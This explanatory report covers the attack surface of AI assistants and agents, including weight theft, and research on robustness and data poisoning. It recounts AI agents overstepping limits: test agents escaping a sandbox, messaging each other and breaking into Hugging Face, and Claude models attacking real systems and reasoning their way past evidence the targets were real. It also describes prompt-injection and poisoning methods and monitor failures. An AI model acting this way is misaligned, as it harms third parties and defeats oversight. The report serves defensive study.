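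The second list covers files, accounts, code and networks. It should show whether the model can only read each item or also change it, and whose permissions the model uses. An assistant logged in as an administrator can do anything the administrator can, even if its only job is to book meeting rooms.

Data can leave the system through channels that include sent emails, web requests, uploads and published code. On-screen answers are also a channel if they can contain links to outside websites.

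### From chatbot to agent with a shell

A company might start with a chatbot, then give it access to a mailbox, and later let it run commands on a computer. An entry is untrusted if someone other than the user and the company can influence its contents. Each pairing of an untrusted entry with a harmful action is one path.

| Stage | Untrusted entries added | Total entries | Harmful actions added | Total actions | Paths |
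|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Training data, pasted text | 2 | Misleading the user | 1 | 2 |
| Email assistant | Incoming email, attachments, memory | 5 | Leaking mail, sending mail in the user's name, deleting or altering mail | 4 | 20 |
| Agent with a shell | Web pages, downloaded files, software packages, command output | 9 | Leaking files or passwords, altering files, gaining extra permissions, disabling safeguards, installing tampered software | 9 | 81 |

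The five actions in the last row follow the categories of harm that Nguyen and colleagues use for their 56 attack scenarios.

The model is the same at every stage, but the number of paths grows about fortyfold. The number of paths is the number of entries times the number of harmful actions, because text from any entry could in principle trigger any action. A new entry therefore adds more risk to a system that can already take more harmful actions. Letting the email assistant read web pages would add four paths, one for each harmful action it can take, whereas each entry adds nine paths to the agent with a shell.

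These totals depend on how finely one divides the categories. Counting PDF files and spreadsheets separately would add paths without changing the system. The totals also don't measure how likely an attack is, and some pairings are far-fetched, such as planted training text that causes the assistant to delete one particular person's mail. The totals are most useful for comparing two versions of the same system.

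For example, the company could limit the email assistant to writing drafts that an employee has to send. That would remove two actions (leaking mail and sending mail in the user's name), which account for 10 of the 20 paths. This works only if employees read the drafts before sending them and the assistant has no other way to send data out.

An agent with a shell is harder to restrict in this way. The agents that Nguyen and colleagues tested did everything through shell commands, issued one at a time, whether reading code, installing a package or contacting an outside server. There is no separate "send" function to switch off, so the operator has to limit what the computer can reach through its network connections, stored passwords and file permissions.

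The table also leaves out paths with several steps. An assistant might save a sentence from a malicious email in its memory on Monday and reread it on Friday, after the company has connected the assistant to a payment system. An agent that copies an outsider's text into a file may later read the file and treat that text as its own work.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Counting paths does not show which combinations are worst. Willison (2025) argues that a system is in danger of data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, which he calls the lethal trifecta.

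An attacker needs all three conditions to steal data. Untrusted content lets an outsider give the model instructions, private data gives the outsider something to steal, and the outward channel delivers it. A program that summarises public web pages for strangers reads untrusted text and sends out answers, but it has no private data to reveal. An assistant that reads only a company's files has access to private data, but outsiders cannot easily give it instructions.

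An email assistant meets all three conditions as soon as it can send mail. Its mailbox contains private information, and anyone who knows the address can send text to it, so one connection can give the assistant both the secrets and an attacker's instructions.

The rule covers only theft. An agent that cannot send data out can still delete files or give its user false information. The rule also assumes that the threat comes from outside text, which was not the case in the 2026 incidents below.

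### Why the model cannot simply ignore planted instructions

Conventional software can often keep instructions and data apart. When a customer types a name into an online shop, the shop's program can send the database a fixed command and pass the name separately, so the database will not run the name as a command, whatever the customer typed.

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and processes all of it with the same matrices. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give priority to the developer and the user. This makes the model less likely to obey planted text, but the priority is only learned, and no other part of the program enforces it. Nguyen and colleagues found that warnings in the prompt cut the success rate of attacks from 58 to 14 percent in an especially vulnerable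 set of cases, but did not stop them all.

Users also want documents to influence what an assistant does. If a colleague emails asking to move a meeting to three o'clock, the assistant should suggest the new time, but it should not send last quarter's invoices to a stranger who emails asking for them. An assistant that ignored every request in incoming mail would be much less useful. It has to judge who is asking and what the user would want, and it can get that wrong.

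### What follows from size, capability and access

A larger model does not add rows to the map. If the company replaced the model in its chatbot with one ten times the size, the chatbot would still have two paths. But size does affect what attackers can do through some entries. Larger models usually train on more text, which gives attackers more places to plant material and makes the text harder to inspect. They also store more facts, so they can probably reveal more private information if their training text contained any. Debar and colleagues list extracting such information among attackers' aims.

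A more capable model can use more of the listed paths, and it can find paths that the map's author missed. Suppose an agent can download software only from an internal server. A weak model can only download software from it, but a model that can find unknown flaws may be able to use the server to reach other machines. More capable models also tend to get more access, because companies give more permissions to models that do useful work with them.

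In the worked example, though, the whole increase from 2 to 81 paths came from permissions that people granted. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, instead measures attack surface by the volume of code that AI systems help to write, but how much that code adds to the attack surface depends on how many flaws it contains.

### Stealing the weights

Size has its clearest effect on the theft of the model itself. A thief who copies a model's parameters, also called its weights, can run it without the owner's safeguards. The time needed to copy them over a network is

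time = parameters × bytes per parameter / transfer rate

A model with 10 trillion parameters, the size rumoured for the largest closed models, takes up 5 terabytes at 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter. Copying it at 100 megabytes a second takes about 14 hours. For a mixture-of-experts model, this calculation uses the total parameter count, since a thief needs all the experts.

| Model | Size at 4 bits | At 100 MB per second | At 10 MB per second | At 1 MB per second |
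|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 88 GB | 15 minutes | 2.4 hours | 1 day |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 3.9 hours | 1.6 days | 16 days |
| Rumoured size, 10 trillion | 5 TB | 14 hours | 5.8 days | 58 days |

(Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights, so nobody needs to steal them, but the model shows what the delay would be at that size.)

Larger models therefore take longer to steal. But cutting the transfer rate from 100 megabytes to 1 megabyte a second makes theft take 100 times as long, which is a bigger factor than the 57-fold increase in size from GPT-3 to a 10-trillion-parameter model. The delay helps only if someone notices the theft and stops it in time.

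In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had put preliminary limits on outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights, to take advantage of the files' large size. It expected eventually to set the limits low enough that a thief would struggle to copy a model before being detected, even after breaking into much of the rest of its systems. Anthropic also required two people to authorise access to weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default and that fewer people and programs have standing access to systems containing weights.

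OpenAI announced similar measures after the Hugging Face intrusion. According to its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI is restricting outbound connections from its research clusters to approved destinations and monitoring those connections for unusual volumes of data.

The limit cannot be zero, because customers must receive their answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists this heavy normal traffic as the attacker's main advantage. Suppose customers receive 1 terabyte of text a day, or about 12 megabytes a second. A thief who took over the whole connection could send out 5 terabytes in five days, but customers would complain as soon as their answers stopped. Hiding the weights in a tenth of the traffic would take 50 days.

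*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text compresses much better than weights, so a provider that compresses its answers can set a lower limit without harming customers. If the answers in the example shrank to a fifth of their size, a thief using a tenth of the new limit would need 250 days. The paper also suggests stricter limits for more capable models. The most capable could be restricted to answering short questions from a smaller model, which would write the full text for the customer.

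*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that thieves can also compress a model's weights, so its published size does not set a minimum on how much data they have to move. If a thief could shrink the 5 terabytes to a quarter of that size, the transfer at 100 megabytes a second would take 3.5 hours. According to the paper, strict upload limits are still one of the simplest and most effective defences.

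None of this helps against someone who carries the weights out on a disk, a case that *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* explicitly excludes. It also doesn't help when an outsider uses the model without moving it. Tom's Hardware reported that a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors allegedly used their access to reach Claude Mythos, which was available only to selected organisations, and then let colleagues use it. This did not require copying the weights, so the model's size gave no protection.

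### EchoLeak, 2025

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by searching a company's documents and putting relevant passages into the model's prompt. It could draw on emails, stored files and Teams conversations, according to the United Nations University. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could use Copilot to steal such data by sending an employee a single email, even if the employee didn't click on anything. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak.

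Copilot met all three of Willison's conditions. The email was untrusted content, the company's documents were private, and the assistant's answers could carry data out of the company. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls the underlying problem a "scope violation". Text from an outsider had caused the model to use data the outsider had no right to see.

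Microsoft had a safeguard at each end of this path, and both failed. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes a classifier meant to recognise injected instructions and a filter meant to remove outside links from answers. Both depended on recognising bad text, and the attack included text they missed. The system lacked a firm separation between outside email and private documents, which would have protected the data even when both safeguards failed.

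Microsoft finished its patch in May 2025, about four months after the report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft applied the fix on its own systems, so customers did not have to do anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence that criminals had used the flaw. But Willison described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and the patch closed only one attack route in one of those products, leaving the general combination in place.

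### The Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The agents' task in the test, called ExploitGym, was to exploit flaws in supplied software, but some looked for the answers elsewhere.

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with restricted connections. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from a service inside OpenAI's research network, and that service could reach the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used it as a way out of the sandbox, though OpenAI's designers would have mapped it as a way in. A map therefore has to include what each connected service can reach.

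Several other safeguards failed. Many test runs used the same password for the package service, and agents that were supposed to work alone used the service to leave each other messages. An agent that found a password or a flaw could share it with the rest. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking, to measure what the models could do without them. This left containment and monitoring as the main protection.

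The monitoring produced warnings that OpenAI did not act on adequately. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises this part of the company's report. The main dates are:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training gain unintended internet access; around this time an internal team notices both that and the messages |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the ExploitGym agents; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
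| 5 July | OpenAI takes the compromised package service offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access through the package service |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own agents |

Fifty-four days passed between the first unintended access and the 19 July alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know the significance of the messages between agents. They repaired the package service without recognising that containment had failed.

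The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories, among other data. Hugging Face was missing a safeguard too. Its servers processed datasets from the public in a way that let a malicious dataset run code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets the company hosts.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts. Its staff then tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes their later reconstruction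 of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

Both companies then changed their systems. Hugging Face closed the routes that had let datasets run code, replaced the exposed passwords and set up alerts that reach a responder within minutes, any day of the week. OpenAI removed the package service from that research environment and put two independent layers of network controls around high-risk agents, which are no longer allowed to reach the internet, even through another service. It also paused some training.

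OpenAI now also has automated monitors that read the agents' written reasoning and alert staff. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for.

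### Anthropic's test runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, about one in 23,500, in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations unconnected to the tests. In the most serious case, the model obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers.

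Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that had built the test environment, so they did not have to break out of it. Nobody had verified that the environment was sealed, the prompts did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack, and nobody monitored the runs as they happened. As at OpenAI, the filters used on public models were deliberately off. Anthropic later admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

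In September 2026, Anthropic added a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems in January. The first search had missed it. The company then scanned about 481 million records, had a Claude model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious as these four.

The delay in detection is worrying in itself. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar criticised Anthropic because the earliest incident known at the time, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the break-ins either.

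Anthropic now requires outside testers of models with reduced safeguards to block internet access by default and to verify the block before every test. Prompts must define what the model may attack, and a monitor must end any run that goes beyond those limits. Testers must also check that each task is solvable, because agents given an impossible task are more likely to look for a solution elsewhere. Prompts must forbid internet use instead of claiming that there is no internet, since that false claim had given the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

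Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values and judgement. It withdrew that view in September, after experiments in which it restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and altered the evidence they saw. When the evidence suggested more clearly that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often but still attacked at about the same rate. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

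The experiments also exposed a weakness in one of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after a run. When Anthropic tested it on the Mythos 5 case, the monitor missed the attack because it concluded from the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. A monitor that is itself a language model has its own entry point for untrusted input, so it belongs on the map. Anthropic's live monitors, which block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in its tests.

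### Greater capability or plain misconfiguration?

One way to tell the two explanations apart is to ask whether a weaker model with the same connections would have caused the same incident, and whether better configuration would have kept the same model from causing it.

EchoLeak was possible because Copilot's design gave it access to private files and strangers' emails at once. The attack did not depend on advanced capability, since Copilot only had to read a document and follow an instruction in it, which models could already do in 2022. Microsoft's customers had not misconfigured the product. They were using it as it came.

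Misconfiguration explains most of what happened at Anthropic. The company believes none of its four incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and it says the models used only basic techniques in the three it reported in July. The models' capability still mattered, because each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and a weaker model would probably have stopped or got stuck much earlier.

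The Hugging Face intrusion is the strongest evidence that a model's capability affects what an attacker can reach. OpenAI had repaired the flaw it knew about, and the agents found another way to the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. A stricter configuration might still have contained them, since they could not have exploited the package service if it had been removed. But OpenAI had designed the environment to balance security against usefulness, based on what it then expected models could do. Once agents can find unknown flaws, a configuration that was safe can stop being safe, because any shared service connected to the internet becomes a weakness, even if its settings are correct.

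Size explains little of this, since OpenAI describes the research model that drove most of the intrusion as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. Part of the difference probably came from training. The research model had trained during the weeks when agents could use the package service to exchange messages and reach the internet, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded such workarounds.

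The tasks also contributed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22 percent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents that worked longest were the most likely to join the discussion.

More capable models are not always more likely to take harmful actions. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. These figures may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models acted harmfully only after writing that they thought, correctly, that the environment was simulated. During the original incidents, an internal model roughly as capable as Mythos 5 stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran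 it from earlier points, it usually continued the attack.

Access can also lead to harm when containment works as planned. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access.

Most of these 2026 cases come from tests in which models had their usual filters switched off and were asked to break into computers, so they exaggerate the risk from ordinary assistants. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and software in its public products could reduce attacks on outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI's trouble with the package service began on 8 May with an ordinary office task. An agent in training could not open the files it needed to complete a spreadsheet, so it tried unsuccessfully to break through the package service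 to get them.

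## Testing whether larger models are harder to attack

A map of an attack surface lists the routes into a system, but how often an attack along one of them succeeds depends largely on the model. The evidence shows that models do not become steadily harder to attack as they grow. If they did, their size would offset some of the extra access that companies give them. Without special training, larger models resist attacks better on some tasks and no better on others. They need fewer examples to learn resistance, but this helps only if developers train them for it.

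### What a fair test requires

A fair test of whether larger models are harder to attack compares models from one family, which share a design and a training method and differ only in size. If a large model from 2026 resists attacks better than a small one from 2023, the difference may have nothing to do with size, because training data and safety measures changed too.

The tester also has to separate the mistakes an attack causes from those the model would have made anyway. Suppose an attack reduces a small model's correct answers from 60 out of 100 to 45, and a large model's from 95 to 76. The attack overturned 15 of the small model's 60 correct answers (25 percent) and 19 of the large model's 95 (20 percent), so the real difference is small. Counting every wrong answer after the attack would give failure rates of 55 and 24 percent, making the large model look more than twice as robust.

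An attack success rate also means little without the attacker's budget, since more attempts bring more successes. The budget can be measured in attempts, steps of an automated search, or computation. The choice of measure matters when models differ in size, because each step against a larger model takes more computation.

Finally, the test has to let attackers adapt, because developers can train a model to resist a fixed list of old attacks without making it resist new ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites adaptive attacks that easily bypassed defences whose reported attack success rate had been zero.

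*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this design. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) also varies size within a family, but it covers attacks on training data. The two large studies of agents, by Dziemian and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues, test finished models that differ in much more than size, so they are better evidence about products than about the effect of size.

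| Study | Varies only size | Attacker's budget | Counts only what the model can do unattacked | Attack adapts to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howe and colleagues | Yes for one family, nearly for another | Search steps and computation | Yes | Yes |
| Souly and colleagues | Yes, with training text in proportion to size | 100, 250 or 500 documents | Does not apply | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | No, but includes a few pairs from one family | One run per attack and task | No | No |
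| Dziemian and colleagues | No | About 272,000 attempts in total | No | Yes |

### Size without special training

Howe and colleagues tested two families of open-weight models. The first was Pythia, a research family whose models were all trained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens. They tested versions with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The second was Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which they tested at 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Its training is more modern but less fully documented.

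The researchers turned most of the models into classifiers, which choose between two labels. A classifier's mistakes are unambiguous, and even the smallest Pythia model correctly labeled 98 percent of emails as spam or not spam. The other five classification tasks were to judge whether a film review was positive, to pick the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, to pick the more harmless of two, to check whether two passwords matched, and to say which of two words was longer. In a seventh task, the chat versions of Qwen2.5 received harmful requests that they were supposed to refuse.

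The attacks automatically searched for a short string of text that changed the model's answer when added to the input. The strongest attack used the model's internal calculations to guide the search, so it required a copy of the weights.

This attack overturned almost all of the smallest Pythia model's correct answers on film reviews, but fewer than 20 percent of the largest model's. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the word-length task. A tester who used only the film reviews would have concluded that larger models are much harder to attack.

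Qwen2.5 gave similarly mixed results. Larger models did better on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam, and not clearly on helpfulness. The differences between sizes were also smaller than in Pythia. Howe and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrower range of sizes, and suspect that Qwen2.5's very large training set, much of it written by larger models, also contributed.

The refusal task was the exception, because every increase in size made Qwen2.5 more robust there. Howe and colleagues favour safety training as the explanation, since these were the only models in the comparison that had already had it. Before any attack, the smallest model refused only 56 percent of the harmful requests, while the largest refused 98 percent, so the rule of counting only what a model gets right before an attack matters a great deal here.

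More computation brought the attacker more success at every size. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ the computation spent, the results roughly follow

ρ/(1 − ρ) = *c* × κᵃ

When attacks rarely succeed, ρ is almost proportional to κᵃ. If *a* is 0.5, for example, an attacker who spends four times as much succeeds about twice as often. Larger models usually had a lower *a*, so extra spending helped the attacker less. The exceptions included the word-length task, where *a* tended to rise with model size.

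### Training models against attacks

Developers usually give models safety training before release, so the more realistic question is how well models of different sizes learn to resist attacks. Howe and colleagues used adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the model, adds the successful attacks to the training data with the correct answers, trains the model on them, and repeats. In each round, they added 200 new attacked examples to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some ordinary.

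Five rounds of training cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90 percent to below 20 percent. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more computation, because each round requires more on a larger model. Large models that started with an advantage kept it, but the training did not widen it.

In large models, the gains also carried over to an attack that differed slightly from the one used in training, but not to one that differed greatly. When the attacker moved the added text from the end of the input to a point 90 percent of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the attacker moved it to the beginning, no model reliably resisted.

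### The offence-defence slope

Howe and colleagues then asked which side gains when both spend more. For each model, they estimated how much computation an attacker needs to reach a success rate of 2 percent, and how this cost rises as the defender spends more on adversarial training. If *A* is the attacker's cost and *D* the defender's, the results for one model roughly follow

*A* = *k* × *D*ˢ

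On a chart with logarithmic scales this is a straight line. Its slope is *s*, and *k* sets its height.

With a slope of 1, doubling the defender's compute doubles the compute an attack needs, so an attacker who also doubles compute still succeeds 2 percent of the time. Howe and colleagues found a slope below 1 at every model size they tested, which favours the attacker. If the slope were 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's compute would multiply the compute an attack needs by only 2⁰·⁵, or about 1.41. An attacker who also doubled compute would then succeed more than 2 percent of the time. The defender would have to quadruple compute to cancel each doubling by the attacker.

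Larger models had higher lines, so attacking them took more computation at a given level of defence. Suppose a larger model has the same slope of 0.5 but a line ten times as high. If both sides keep doubling their computation, the attacker gains a factor of 1.41 with each doubling and closes the tenfold gap after six or seven. A larger model therefore delays the attacker. Defenders would win in the long run only if developers kept making models larger and the lines kept rising, which Howe and colleagues consider possible but have not shown.

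The slope compares how fast each side's compute grows, not how much each side uses. A defender does adversarial training once, while the attacker in this calculation spends compute on every input. The defender can therefore use much less compute in total and still have that advantage shrink with each doubling. The slope also applies only when the attacker uses the attack the defender trained against. With a new attack, the slope was even less favourable to the defender.

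The evidence that lines rise with size is weakest for the largest models. To use a similar amount of compute on each model, Howe and colleagues gave the largest Pythia model only 5 rounds of adversarial training, against 60 for the smallest, so its line is based on few points. They adversarially trained Qwen2.5 models only up to 7 billion parameters. Kimi K3 stores about 240 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model, so extending a trend from classifiers to it is a large extrapolation. Finding attacks for training with less compute could also change the slope, and commercial providers add other defences, such as filters on inputs and outputs.

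### Planted instructions across 19 models

For agents, the more relevant attack is a planted instruction. Nguyen and colleagues ran 56 attack scenarios against 19 models, giving each model up to 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and deploying software. Of the 41,824 attacked runs, 26,220 had no added defence, and in those the average success rate across the 19 models was 19.6 percent.

Four pairs of open-weight models give some idea of the effect of size. The last pair comes from a separate test with 400 combinations of attack and task, so its rates are not comparable with the others.

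| Smaller model | Attack success | Larger model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 29.9% | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 22.0% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 18.7% | Gemma 3, 27 billion | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 20.9% | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 25.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 25.8% | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 29.6% |

The larger model did better in two pairs and worse in two. In the last pair, which has the greatest size difference, the uncertainty intervals overlap, so there may be no real difference. The Llama pairs also compare different versions of the model, which were trained differently.

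General ability predicted robustness only weakly. Across the 16 models charted, the correlation between attack success and scores on the MMLU-Pro exam questions was −0.28, so models with better scores tended to be slightly less vulnerable. The scores accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in attack success (the correlation squared). With so few models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to +0.25, so the data are consistent with no relationship, or even a weak one in the opposite direction.

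The number of steps a model took was a better predictor. Models that took more steps on the same tasks without an attack were more vulnerable when attacked, with a correlation of 0.50. Among runs by the same model, longer ones were no more likely to go wrong, which counts against the explanation that longer runs expose an agent to more planted text. Models that take many steps may instead share another trait, such as a tendency to follow up everything they read.

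GPT-5 shows that a capable model can be easy to mislead. Attacks on it succeeded in 26.3 percent of runs, compared with 12.6 percent for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4 percent for the much less capable GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as steps it had to complete before the user's task, and carried out both. It finished the user's task in 94.3 percent of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only the result would rarely have noticed the attack.

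These rates depend partly on how the attacks are scored. Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each agent had followed the planted instruction. They also ran automatic checks for traces of an attack, such as an altered password file. By those checks, GPT-5.4's rate was 19.6 percent instead of 12.6, much closer to GPT-5's 25.8. In a sample of runs that people also labelled, the judge missed 24 of 60 successful attacks. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the judge probably does better overall, but its rates may still be too low.

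The lowest score, 3.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading for another reason. Sonnet 4.6 often reached the spending limit for a run before finishing. An agent that stops early has fewer chances to obey a planted instruction, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the score as evidence of robustness. The automatic checks put Sonnet 4.6's rate at 11.4 percent. Weak models can look safe for a similar reason. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed only 17.5 percent of the tasks without an attack, so its below-average attack rate of 16.8 percent may partly reflect failure to carry out instructions of any kind.

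The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in their own simple agent program and repeated them in two commercial coding tools with the same models, and 102 of 456 worked again. Some of the drop is expected, because they repeated only attacks that had worked once, and a few of those successes would have been luck. Even so, the success rate of attacks on a model in one program is a poor estimate of the rate in another.

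### What prompts and training add

The same study shows that a change in the prompt can matter more than a large change in size. Nguyen and colleagues told five models to follow only the user's original request and repeated the reminder after every piece of text the agent read. These warnings, mentioned earlier, cut average attack success from 58.2 to 14.3 percent on especially vulnerable tasks. This 44-point drop cannot carry over to the full set, where the average was only 19.6 percent before the warnings. The attacks were also written in advance, and an attacker who knew about the reminder could try to get around it.

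Training Llama to ignore planted instructions, which produced SecAlign, also worked. It cut the attack success rate from 25.8 to 11.5 percent in the model with 8 billion parameters and from 29.6 to 7.8 percent in the one with 70 billion. The larger model was no safer before the training but improved more. This fits the finding that larger models learn robustness from fewer examples. However, the intervals around 11.5 and 7.8 percent overlap, and two models are not enough to establish a trend.

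### A public competition

Fixed attacks test how well a model resists known tricks. To test models against newly invented ones, Dziemian and colleagues held a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. An attack counted as successful only if it led the agent to take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, left no sign of this in the agent's final answer to the user.

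All 13 models failed some of the time. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 percent of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 percent. Overall, 8,648 attacks succeeded, or 3.2 percent of attempts. General ability and robustness were again only weakly related, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and highly vulnerable.

The seventeenfold difference between the best and worst model is too large to dismiss, but the test conditions varied. Most models ran without written reasoning, although Gemini 2.5 Pro used it. Participants could also move freely between models and scenarios, so some models may have faced more skilled attackers. The organisers reduced this problem by hiding the models' names, and between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models.

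Even a success rate of a few percent is a risk, because attempts take little effort to repeat. For an even chance of at least one success, an attacker needs about 138 independent attempts at a success rate of 0.5 percent, but only 8 at 8.5 percent. Successes in the competition also rose almost linearly with the number of attempts, so participants had not run out of ideas by the end. Some of their methods worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against models from several developers.

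The success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per verdict. Participants could try an attack repeatedly and request a verdict only when it seemed to have worked. Of the 67,634 verdicts they requested, 12.8 percent confirmed a success, four times the rate per attempt.

The same problem affects the prompt-injection rates that developers publish in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. If a model fails on 0.5 percent of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times would have a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Both rates would correctly describe the same model. Rates from two system cards are therefore comparable only if they count the same thing, allow the same number of attempts, and come from tests with the same safeguards switched on.

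The competition's scenarios would usually be harder for real attackers than for participants, who could see the conversation up to the point of the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. An outsider would have to guess both. But participants had only one chance to influence each conversation, while a real attacker might be able to send a second email after seeing the reply to the first.

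### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning is harder when the attacker has to get more text into the training data. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker needed to supply a fixed percentage of that data, for example 0.1 percent. If so, larger models would be harder to poison in practice, because they train on more text. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens, 0.1 percent is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

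Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio from Chinchilla, and the rest on half or twice that. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

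The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The largest model was trained on almost 22 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

A likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the poison being a smaller share of the text. The same ability lets them learn resistance from fewer examples in adversarial training, so it helps whoever supplies the examples, whether developer or attacker.

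The result held up in several variations. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text for the two smaller model sizes made little difference. Souly and colleagues also resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. They found the same pattern when they used a small additional data set to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

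Larger models are easier to poison because their training sets take in text from more places, and an attacker still needs to plant only about 250 documents somewhere in the set. This does not mean that a larger model is more vulnerable to each document.

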